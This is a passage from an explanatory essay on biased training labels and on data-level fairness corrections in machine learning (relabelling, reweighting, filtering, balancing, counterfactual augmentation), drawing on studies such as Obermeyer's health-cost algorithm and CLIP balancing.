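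The same data do fit a world in which men and women with the same degree have equal chances, and someone has mislabelled a third of the successful women. Favier and colleagues call this condition "we're all equal", although it differs from Friedler's condition of the same name. Even when an account of how the bias arose fits the data, the data may not show how strong the bias was. Another of their datasets fits any shared true rate between a third and two-thirds.

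This reasoning can also mislead. In the evening-degree example, the groups were equally qualified, but a model can still predict all 200 decisions perfectly because the managers' mistakes weren't random. Perfect prediction rules out random mislabelling of equally qualified groups, but it doesn't show that the groups differ in qualifications.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Researchers often report that a model loses accuracy as it becomes fairer. In the CV example, as in the original hiring example, the apparent loss comes from the biased labels. Measured against those labels, the equal-opportunity constraint raises the number of mistakes from 45 to 55, but it actually cuts them from 70 to 40.

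Experiments with both biased and unbiased labels have found that the choice of labels can change which correction method appears best. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) used student data containing real exam results and judgements from annotators whom researchers had primed to be biased against male students. Its proposed method outperformed existing ones when scored against the exam results, but wrongly appeared worse when scored against the biased judgements. *ABCFair* (2024) trained several fairness methods on biased labels in school performance data, then compared them on both biased and unbiased labels. As fairness increased, accuracy fell on the biased labels and rose on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

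Favier and colleagues go too far in calling the trade-off false. In these experiments, the researchers knew that some labels were biased and had better ones to compare them with. If the managers were fair and only 30 people in B were qualified, statistical parity would lower real accuracy by at least ten percentage points. A drop in measured accuracy could therefore be a real loss or the result of removing an error, depending on whether the managers were fair.

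### Evidence from outside the files

Given a reliable work test, the random audit of rejected applicants could distinguish between the two histories with only a small sample. If the managers were fair, a sample of ten from B's 70 rejected applicants would include no qualified people. If 20 of the 70 were qualified, the chance of finding none would be less than 3%. A larger audit could also estimate how much of the gap is real. If ten of the 70 were qualified, B would have 40 qualified applicants in total, and α would be 0.5.

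Later outcomes can help when testing isn't possible. The employer might find out how rejected applicants performed in similar jobs elsewhere. But other firms may have hired only the best of them, or may share the managers' prejudice.

For arrests, researchers need a measure of offending that doesn't depend on the police. Blum and Stangl defend their assumption of equal base rates partly by citing evidence that, for some alleged crimes, groups offend at similar rates but are arrested at very different rates. This evidence supports "we're all equal" only for those crimes, so a developer would need separate evidence for others.

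## What do better collection and better labels achieve?

An employer that gives rejected applicants a work test produces new evidence instead of adjusting old records. Researchers have taken the same approach by changing what a label records, who supplies it, how they word the question, or which people enter the data. In the best-documented case, a new label removed 84% of a measured racial gap, although the model never used race. These repairs require money, time or some loss of privacy, and some also depend on deciding what the model is for, which cannot be settled by measurement.

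### Predicting illness instead of cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these products at a large academic hospital.

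The software used insurance claims from one year, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and health. They checked whether, at any given score R,

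average Y for Black patients with score R = average Y for White patients with score R

where Y is the outcome of interest. The software came close to passing when Y was cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. It failed when Y was illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

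Both results can be true because Black patients' care costs $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. All the patients were insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel or take time off work, and that distrust and doctors' biases also reduce the care Black patients receive. A later study led by Johns Hopkins researchers, reported by Medical Xpress (2023), fits this account. It found that Black adults had much lower health spending than equally healthy White adults in the least racially integrated areas, but almost the same spending in the most integrated ones.

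To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models differed only in what they predicted, and none used race. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest. "Avoidable costs" are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
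|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs almost doubled the Black share of the group. The group also accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters only if the programme exists to save money. Even if it does, Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, which is a reason to predict avoidable costs. The change required a decision about what the programme was for, but not about how many Black patients it should include. A count of chronic conditions is only one way to measure need, and it ignores severity, although tests of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same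 score.

The study's abstract reports a larger effect, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. The simulation measures how unequal the selection was. A retrained model would not raise the share as much, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance.

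Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had given the same number of places to the patients with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers then suggested a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This label cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the features or the training process.

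This repair cost little because the diagnoses were already in the records and the researchers worked with the manufacturer unpaid. The main obstacle was getting access to both the software's scores and confidential medical records. The researchers could not publish the records, so they released a synthetic version.

### Who supplies the label, and what they are asked

Medical records can also contain experts' mistakes. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses a 2021 study by Pierson and others, who looked for such mistakes in radiologists' grading of knee X-rays. Black patients report worse knee pain than other patients with the same X-ray grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, such as from stress. But the standard grading scale might also miss some of the damage, because researchers developed it decades ago in white British populations.

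The researchers trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from an X-ray. As a secondary task, it also learned to predict the radiologists' grades. Because the X-ray was its only input, the network could learn to predict only pain that had some visible sign in the image. The researchers tested it on 1,295 patients who were not in its training data.

On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap was still 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade, but 6.1 among those with the same network score. The grades therefore accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's scores for 43%. The network's scores predicted pain better than the grades did even among patients of the same race, which suggests that the network was not just recognising race from the X-rays. The scores also helped to predict who would be in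 severe pain at later visits, after the researchers allowed for current pain.

Neither measure predicts pain well. The network explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees and the grades explained 10%, and the researchers couldn't determine which features of the knee the network was using. They calculated that judging severity by its scores instead of the grades would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. The study couldn't show whether those patients would benefit from surgery.

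The pain scores came from a publicly funded project that had examined patients repeatedly over four years, so this kind of label can be slow and expensive to collect. Using the scores also meant treating patients' reports as evidence about their knees, whereas earlier researchers had tended to treat the radiologist's grade as the objective measure. This choice led to predictions that the researchers could test, even though it looks like a value judgement.

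The wording of a question can change a label too. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They collected 2,000 images or short texts per rule. For each item, 20 people who had not seen the rule said which features were present, and the researchers counted a violation whenever someone marked at least one. Another 20 people read the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it.

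The two methods should logically agree, but labelling the facts produced more violations in every setting. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The gap remained when the people labelling facts knew what the labels were for, such as deciding whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge a violation give the benefit of the doubt, because a false accusation can harm someone.

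Carelessness may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. If people wrongly mark an absent feature 5% of the time, they will make at least one such mistake 14% of the time when asked about three absent features. But the people who judged violations also marked 11 of the 12 features less often, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Measured against people's direct judgements, models trained on factual labels also reported more false violations than models trained on direct judgements. The loss of accuracy was comparable to throwing away 50–95% of the training data. The error made the models harsher towards everyone, so most of it is not label bias. In a preliminary check on comments, the gap between the two models' violation rates was 13.5 percentage points when a comment mentioned men and 14.6 when it mentioned women.

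Labels of this kind take a lot of work to collect. Each setting required 40,000 direct judgements, and a new rule would require new ones, whereas a developer can reuse factual labels. The experiment also treats people's direct judgements as the right answers. Balagopalan and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether a judge should establish the facts first and then apply the rule. An organisation that wants strict enforcement might prefer factual labels, but one that wants to reproduce human leniency needs direct judgements and should collect them in conditions that limit the judges' prejudices.

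### Collecting more data about some groups

In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* made under-representation in face datasets a public issue. They tested commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs and found that it made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. A follow-up audit published in 2019 found that the companies had improved their products, especially for that group, but outsiders couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from adding photographs.

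More examples of a group usually help, but each one helps less than the last. A simple model of the error for group B is

error = floor + c/√n

where n is the number of training examples from B. Suppose the floor is 5% and c is 100 percentage points. With 100 examples the error is 15%, with 400 it is 10%, and with 1,600 it is 7.5%. The first 300 extra examples remove five points of error, and the next 1,200 remove only 2.5. No amount of data takes the error below 5%, because the floor reflects how little the features reveal about the outcome. If the labels for B are biased, the error measured against them may fall while the real error stays high.

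A developer with a fixed budget must also decide how to divide it between groups. Suppose the same formula applies to group A, and the developer can afford 1,000 examples in total.

| Examples from A and B | Error for A | Error for B | Average error if 90% of users are in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 8.3% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| 500 and 500 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Splitting the training examples equally between A and B helps B far more than it hurts A, but it slightly raises the average error because most users are in A. We can measure how each group's error changes with the number of examples, but whether the gain for B justifies the loss for A is a value judgement. If someone pays for extra examples of B instead, A loses nothing and that judgement isn't needed.

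In practice, data from one group can also reduce a model's error on another, so a more realistic formula includes the total number of examples as well as the number from the group itself. *Representation Matters* (2021) tests a scaling model on a range of datasets by changing each group's share while holding the total size fixed. It also simulates a developer fitting the curves to a small pilot sample and then deciding whose data to collect next. The pilot takes some time, but it could prevent a developer from paying for examples that barely reduce the error.

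The knee study shows how the composition of training data affects a model. The researchers retrained the network on a dataset without any Black patients and on five equally large datasets that included them. The network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the radiologists' grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times when Black patients were included. Since the datasets were the same size, the network must have learned something from the Black patients' X-rays that it could not learn from more X-rays of other people.

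Collecting photographs of under-represented people raises a privacy problem, as IBM discovered when it used pictures from Flickr. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, published in Nature in 2025, introduced an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), from a project Xiang led at Sony AI. The researchers compared FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets, most of which used images scraped from the internet. The creators of only four mentioned obtaining consent, and the creators of seven well-known datasets had withdrawn them.

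FHIBE contains more than 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. The participants gave up some privacy, but they received detailed information about the risks before they agreed to take part. They also described themselves, so an auditor doesn't have to guess their group from their appearance. Nature Asia reports that the researchers found the dataset challenging and expensive to create.

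FHIBE's purpose is to test models, as Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, explain. It can show that a model fails more often for some people, or under certain lighting or with certain cameras, but a developer needs other data to fix the failure. Its size also limits what it can show. It has an average of about 25 people per country or region. If a model fails for 10% of people, the standard error of a failure rate measured on 25 people is

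√(0.1 × 0.9 / 25) = 6 percentage points

so FHIBE is much better suited to comparing large groups than individual countries. This is also why a test set may deliberately include more members of a small group than the population does. The aim is to measure the group's error rate precisely, which implies nothing about how often its members should appear in a model's outputs.

### Collecting the outcomes that past decisions hid

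Filling the gaps that selective labels leave requires giving a chance to a few people who would normally be rejected. The exploring model that Li and colleagues tested on job applications does this by giving a bonus for uncertainty. Details that can affect the bonus include an unusual college major, a different region and an unusual work history, according to HR Dive.

A simplified version shows why the bonus is temporary. Suppose that 10% of interviewed applicants with a certain background are hired, and that the company has interviewed n of them. Their score is

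10% + 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / n)

This is about 22% when n is 25, 16% when n is 100 and 11% when n is 2,500. At first, these applicants can outrank people from a familiar background whose hiring rate is 15%. If their true rate is 10%, they lose that advantage as evidence accumulates. If it is 20%, the company has found good candidates it would otherwise have ignored. The method has no target for any group's share of interviews.

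Li and colleagues estimate that exploration would at first have led to five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model. The benefit comes later, and only if the company keeps updating the model. When the researchers simulated changes in applicant quality over time, exploring models learned about those changes more effectively. An employer can see the result of an interview within weeks, but a lender may wait years to find out whether someone repays.

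These models also depend on fair outcomes. If managers hire only 60% of the qualified people they interview from group B, exploration will produce a very precise estimate of 60%. It fills in missing labels but doesn't correct biased ones. It also raises a question of fairness between individuals, since an applicant with good, well-understood prospects may lose an interview to someone about whom the company wants to learn more. How much applicants should lose out in this way can't be settled with better statistics.

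### When one group's records are less reliable

Sometimes a developer can't collect better data in time and has to work with features that mean different things for different groups. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studies this problem in models that predict colorectal cancer. Doctors use family history to decide who needs screening, but earlier studies found that clinicians document this history less well for Black patients.

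The data covered 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69% of whom were Black. Cancer was more common among Black participants, but only 5.9% of them reported a family history of it, compared with 8.4% of White participants, and 7.2% didn't know, compared with 4.4%. Among White participants of the same age, a known family history multiplied the odds of developing cancer within ten years by 1.74. Among Black participants the figure was 0.98 (margin of error 0.72 to 1.29), or practically no effect.

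A model without race has to use one figure for everyone. With race included, Zink and colleagues' model becomes

odds of cancer = baseline × 1.802^F × 1.376^B × 0.564^(F × B)

where F is 1 for a known family history, B is 1 for a Black participant, and both are otherwise 0. The baseline depends on age, sex, lifestyle and past screening. The table compares people who have the same baseline.

| | Relative odds without race in the model | Relative odds with race in the model |
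|---|---|---|
| White, no known family history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White, known family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no known family history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, known family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

Without race, the model underestimated the risk for Black participants, most of whom had no known family history. Including race raised their share of the half of participants the model rated riskiest from 66.1% to 74.4%, which could give more of them access to screening. The change barely affected how well the model ranked people. The chance that it gave a higher score to a Black participant who developed cancer than to one who didn't rose from 0.608 to 0.611.

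Missing family histories probably explain only part of this pattern. Suppose that 10% of people in both groups have a family history, that it multiplies their risk by 1.8, and that half of the Black participants' histories are missing. Then 5 of every 95 Black participants with no recorded history have one, which raises that group's average risk by about 4%. A recorded history would still multiply the risk by 1.73, far above 0.98. Something else must contribute, such as wrongly reported histories or a real difference in how strongly family history predicts risk. Zink and colleagues tried other ways of coding the answers and added controls for income, education and insurance, and their results held. The model's predictions can improve even if the exact cause is unclear.

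Their approach needs no new medical information, but patients have to disclose their race, and two people of different races who answer every other question identically receive different scores. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier race adjustments in medicine relied on dubious data or made disparities worse, and that including race may not help when the label itself is biased. Statistics can show whether the adjustment makes predictions more accurate, but not whether patients and doctors should accept different scores for people of different races. More reliable family histories would reduce the need for the adjustment, but clinics would have to spend time collecting them, and some patients don't know their family history.

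## What do reweighting, filtering and artificial data achieve?

A developer who can't get better records can give some examples more weight, delete others, or add artificial ones. These corrections reliably change the composition of the data, but they change the model's behaviour less reliably and sometimes reduce quality. None of them determines which composition is right.

### Weights that equalise the groups

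A standard formula for reweighting comes from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. Each example with group g and label y gets the weight

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

The numerator is the share of the data that this combination would have if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. In the hiring files, group B makes up 50% of applicants, and the managers hired 40% of all applicants. If group and hiring were unrelated, people hired from B would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the files. They make up only 15%, so each gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.15 = 1.33.

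| | Number in the files | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, group A | 50 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Rejected, group A | 50 | 1.20 | 60 |
| Hired, group B | 30 | 1.33 | 40 |
| Rejected, group B | 70 | 0.86 | 60 |

Both groups now have a hiring rate of 40%. But if the managers were biased, 50% of each group is qualified. The formula keeps the overall hiring rate fixed, so it shares the 80 recorded hires equally between the groups and can't restore the 20 that the managers wrongly withheld.

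Equal rates in the data don't guarantee equal predictions either. Suppose the features show whether each person is qualified and which group they belong to. Qualified people in A still get a score of 1. For qualified people in B, reweighting counts the 30 hires as 40 and the 20 wrongful rejections as about 17, so their score rises from 0.6 to 40/57, or about 0.7. An employer who fills 80 places with the highest scorers will still take 50 people from A and 30 from B.

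The weights can matter more when the employer uses a cut-off. If the managers had hired only 20 of the 50 qualified people in B, recalculated weights would raise the score for qualified people in B from 0.4 to 0.59, so they would all pass a cut-off of 0.5.

Kamiran and Calders also propose changing labels, which they call massaging. The number to change in each group is

gap × n_A × n_B / N = 0.2 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 10

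where n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups and N is the total. The developer turns ten of B's rejections into hires and ten of A's hires into rejections, choosing the cases that a preliminary model considers borderline. In the hiring example, everyone hired from A was qualified, so half of these changes would create new errors. Jiang and Nachum add a legal concern, which is that a court might regard training on changed labels as training on falsified data. Another variant, preferential sampling, leaves the labels alone and duplicates or deletes borderline examples.

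Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on 48,842 census records, using a decision tree to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model predicted a high income 16.5 percentage points more often for men than for women. Deleting the sex column left the gap at 16.7 points. Preferential sampling cut it to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from about 86% to 84%. Reweighting generally offered a somewhat worse trade-off than massaging or preferential sampling.

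If the census recorded incomes correctly, that loss of accuracy is real. The gap is then historical bias, and a developer who removes it is choosing to predict something other than who earned more. Kamiran and Calders accept that requiring no gap can be too strict. For example, they think a car insurer could acceptably turn away more men than women if more of the men had caused accidents.

### Weights that try to recover the true labels

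Jiang and Nachum use weights to recover the unbiased labels that they assume lie behind the recorded ones. Since the bias in their model multiplies everyone's odds of a favourable label in a group by the same factor, the right weights can undo it. For people in the affected group, the weights are

favourable label: e^λ / (1 + e^λ)

unfavourable label: 1 / (1 + e^λ)

where λ measures the strength of the bias. The developer doesn't know λ, so the algorithm searches for it:

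1. Train a model with equal weights and measure how far the group's rate of favourable predictions is from the overall rate.
2. Raise λ if the group's rate is too low, or lower it if the rate is too high.
3. Calculate new weights from λ.
4. Retrain the model, and repeat from the measurement.

The earlier example with CVs shows how this differs from Kamiran and Calders's formula. Half the applicants in each group have strong CVs. Of the applicants with strong CVs, 80% are qualified, compared with 20% of those with weak CVs. Suppose the managers judge A correctly but cut the odds of a favourable label for everyone in B to a quarter of what they should be. The algorithm should settle where e^λ is 4, which gives B's favourable labels a weight of 0.8 and its unfavourable ones 0.2. The table shows the chance of a favourable label that a model would learn.

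| | True chance | Biased records | Kamiran and Calders's weights | Jiang and Nachum's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong CV | 80% | 80% | 72% | 80% |
| A, weak CV | 20% | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| B, strong CV | 80% | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| B, weak CV | 20% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

Jiang and Nachum's weights recover the truth here because the example meets their assumptions. If the managers had been fair and B really had fewer qualified applicants, the algorithm would have produced the same weights, which would have been wrong. The original hiring example breaks a different assumption, because qualified people there had a true chance of 100%, and multiplying the odds by any factor cannot turn that into the 60% in B's records.

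Jiang and Nachum compared their method with ordinary training and two other corrections on five datasets, using four tests of fairness. Their method came closest to satisfying the test in 15 of the 20 comparisons. On the census data, it cut the violation of statistical parity from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. The error rate rose much more, from 11.6% to 30.1%, when the model predicted which communities had high crime rates. These error rates were measured against the recorded labels, so they don't show whether the method's predictions moved closer to the truth.

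To test that, Jiang and Nachum took images of handwritten digits and changed the labels of a random 20% to "2". A model trained on the altered labels identified 88.2% of new digits correctly. When they applied their weights in training, accuracy rose to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on the true labels. However, they had set the algorithm's target for 2s at 10% of predictions, which is the correct share. An employer doesn't know the correct share of qualified applicants unless it collects new evidence.

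### Repairing the damage from a filter

When OpenAI built DALL·E 2, an image generator released in 2022, it knew exactly which distortion in the training data it wanted to undo, because its own filtering had caused it. According to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images. It set them to catch nearly all objectionable images, even if they also flagged many acceptable ones. They removed about 5% of the dataset, although most of those images broke no rule.

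To check the filter's effect, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered-data version produced more men than women, while the filtered-data version produced almost only men. The filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

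The remedy was to give more weight to the kinds of image that the filter had made scarcer. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection, and used the weight

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The classifier had to be fairly crude, because a very accurate one would have learned the filter's own rule instead of the broad categories of image that the filter had thinned out. With the weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values. GLIDE's outputs also moved much closer to those of the unfiltered version, though OpenAI gave no figure for this.

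The weights were meant to match the unfiltered data, which already led to more images of male than female chief executives. OpenAI was correcting only the bias its filter had added, and it described the bias in the original data as a harder problem that it was still studying. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for the next version, again mentions sexualised images of women and biases in the filtering classifier. Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers still use weights of this kind, since reports on newer models often give little detail about filtering.

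A developer could also use a filter to move data away from the world as it is. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) argue in *Why we need biased AI* that developers should deliberately select examples of ethically desirable behaviour instead of trying to "debias" datasets. They regard neutrality as itself a contestable political position. They present their proposal as tentative and offer no technical method, and someone would have to decide which behaviour is desirable. The accidental effects of OpenAI's filter also suggest that a filter meant to shift the data could remove much more than its designers intended.

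### Swapping gender in text

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped, so that "he is an engineer" also appears as "she is an engineer". *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions. If a text collection has 75 sentences about male engineers and 25 about female ones, the two-sided version keeps the originals and adds the swapped copies, giving 100 of each. The one-sided version uses only the swapped copies, giving 25 sentences about men and 75 about women. Developers use it to further train an existing model, where the reversed pattern can offset the one the model has already learned. The third version, counterfactual data substitution, swaps the gendered words in each sentence with a set probability. A probability of one half gives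 about 50 of each without enlarging the collection.

The method needs no estimate of how many engineers are women, because it aims for an even split in every occupation. It also produces some unnatural text. Swapping gendered words mechanically turns "she gave birth" into "he gave birth", and "her" may need to become either "his" or "him".

Parihar and colleagues measured the loss of language quality in two older models, BERT and GPT-2. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a stereotyped phrase to its opposite, with 50 meaning no preference. The language score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful phrase to a meaningless one. The last row shows their own method, in which a larger model rewrites each swapped sentence with more context. They then discard the 30% of rewrites that the smaller model is most uncertain about.

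| | BERT: stereotype | BERT: language | GPT-2: stereotype | GPT-2: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60.0 | 79.9 | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| Simple swapping | 58.6 | 68.4 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Rewritten and filtered | 57.8 | 78.7 | 56.1 | 75.3 |

Simple swapping lowered BERT's language quality by more than 11 points and reduced stereotyping only very slightly. Rewriting restored most of the quality, but BERT still favored the stereotype in almost 58% of cases.

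A simple swap can reduce an accuracy gap more than text written by a large model. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) compared the two on a classification task in which the original model's accuracy differed by 7.2 percentage points between examples about men and examples about women. Swapping reduced the gap to 0.7 points and the generated text reduced it to 1.9, but the study favours the generated text because its sentences are more varied.

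The best evidence that such changes to text can change a model comes from *Rewriting History*, by Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025). They reran short stretches of pretraining for OLMo 2, an open language model, after changing some of the documents. In documents that mentioned an occupation the model stereotyped, they replaced the pronouns that fitted the stereotype with those of the other gender. They then asked the model which of two people a pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design".

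After the change, the model's accuracy depended less on whether the pronoun fitted the stereotype. This held for both model sizes the researchers tested and for occupations associated with either gender. Some bias remained, which suggests that recent text about those occupations wasn't its only source. The researchers measured the effect immediately after the altered stretch of pretraining, so they don't know how much of it would have lasted through the rest.

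### Balancing images and captions

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test of balancing at Google DeepMind. They trained over 150 versions of CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text, each on a billion image–caption pairs. They distinguished two kinds of bias. Representation bias is an overall preference for one gender, such as matching pictures that contain no evidence of gender with "man" more often than with "woman". Association bias is a link between gender and something else, in this case occupation.

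Their algorithm gives each example a weight q between 0 and 1, which is its chance of staying in the data. Let s be 1 if an example shows a woman and 0 otherwise, let y be 1 if it shows a certain occupation, and let π be the chosen share of women. The algorithm looks for weights that make both of these averages close to zero:

average of q × (s − π)

average of q × (s − π) × y

The first condition requires women to make up a share π of the whole dataset, and the second requires the same share within each occupation. The developer has to set π, and the algorithm works for any value the data allow. In these experiments, balancing removed about 10% of the examples.

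Balancing reduced both kinds of bias, but a model might still associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and other captions link machines with men. The researchers therefore also removed gender's links with many related terms, such as "computer" and "briefcase". This further reduced the model's overall preference for one gender, but left stronger links between gender and occupations than balancing alone did. The researchers think the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

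Balancing also made the models better at classifying images but worse at retrieving the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. The researchers traced both effects to the removal of images of people. Standard classification tests contain few people, while more than 40% of the images in one of the retrieval tests show people.

This drawback disappeared when the researchers used a newer design, SigLIP, and first discarded pairs whose caption didn't fit the image. With balanced data, the correct caption was among the model's first five choices for 87.1% of images, compared with 86.0% without balancing. But much of the bias remained. The researchers showed the model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. For the most skewed occupation, the difference between how often it chose each gender fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points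 on one set of faces, which means the model still chose one gender about 65% of the time.

### Artificial examples, and equal numbers with unequal quality

A developer can train a generator to produce as many examples of the smaller group as needed, instead of removing examples of the larger one. This gives the developer complete control over the dataset's composition, but the generator can only draw on what it has learned. If it has seen few people from the smaller group, another thousand artificial examples may repeat the same few patterns. Training successive models on such output carries further risks.

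Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, show that a generator can produce the right number of people from each group and still depict one group badly. If its proportions match those of the target data, its overall error is a weighted average of its errors for each group:

overall error = share of A × error for A + share of B × error for B

In one of the paper's examples, two groups of equal size have an overall error of 1, but their individual errors are 0.02 and 1.98. The paper proves more generally that, unless the overall error is zero, a model can match the target proportions exactly and still do worse for one group than for every other.

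Researchers found gaps between men and women in existing models' precision (the share of generated examples that could pass for real ones) and recall (the share of real variety that the model can reproduce). Even after they fixed the numbers of men and women, the groups differed by up to 3.2 percentage points in precision and 7.7 in recall for generated faces, and by up to 25.4 and 15.1 points for biographies written by language models. Precision was usually higher for women and recall higher for men, so the generated examples of women tended to be more realistic but less varied.

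Reweighting reduced some of these gaps, but not consistently. Min-max training, which concentrates on whichever group currently has the larger error, worked more reliably. In one face generator, it cut the gap in a combined measure of precision and recall from 2.2 points to 0.3, while reweighting cut it to 0.6. In the language model with the largest gap, though, both methods only reduced it from 40.4 points to about 35. Min-max training also lowered recall for the better-served group in the face generator from 91.7% to 86.6%, and whether the smaller gap justifies that loss is a value judgement.

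Having few examples in the data doesn't always explain which groups fare worse. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (Archbold, Hassan and Cheung, 2026) studied artificial faces from generators trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one photograph can influence the result. This could make sensitive collections of faces safer to use. The researchers gave every generator the same list of labels, so each artificial dataset had the same intended composition. They then trained classifiers on the artificial faces and tested them on real photographs.

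On FairFace, a dataset labelled by race, gender and age, the classifiers' average score fell from 0.87 without privacy protection to 0.60 with moderate protection, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Scores generally fell more for rarer groups, with a correlation of −0.73 between a group's share of the data and its loss. But they also fell by more than 20% for people aged 20 to 29 and for Latino or Hispanic people, although each group made up over 15% of the data. With strong protection, the average score was 0.51 and the correlation disappeared, perhaps because the classifiers had learned so little about any group. On a second dataset, of celebrities, a group's share of the data explained almost none of its loss at either level of protection. Developers therefore have to test how useful the artificial examples are for each group, as well as count them.

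### Which corrections survive further training

Developers often train a model again after correcting it for bias, for example by fine-tuning it on a company's own documents. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) warns that this can undo the correction, because neural networks tend to lose what they learned earlier when they are trained on something new.

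Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested this by switching between balanced and ordinary data partway through training. Representation bias depended heavily on whichever data came last, even if that was only the final 10%. A short period on balanced data can therefore correct it, and a short period on ordinary data can bring it back. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. A link between gender and occupation is thus harder to correct with brief fine-tuning at the end, but the correction also wears off more slowly. The researchers recommend using balanced data from the start.

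The evidence on language models is mixed. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that a bias correction made during one round of fine-tuning could carry over to a later task without further correction. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) found that interventions before fine-tuning had minimal effect on the bias of the final classifiers, while slight changes to how often words appeared together in the fine-tuning data had a significant effect. The studies used different corrections, which may explain the disagreement.

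Storing a correction separately can protect it when a model is trained again. *PEFTDebias* (2023) trained a small set of additional parameters on gender-swapped text, then froze them while the rest of the model learned a new task, and reported that this reduced bias in the finished model. Weights like Kamiran and Calders's can't be carried over in this way because they are calculated for a particular set of records. An employer that retrains its hiring model on next year's files has to recalculate the weights.

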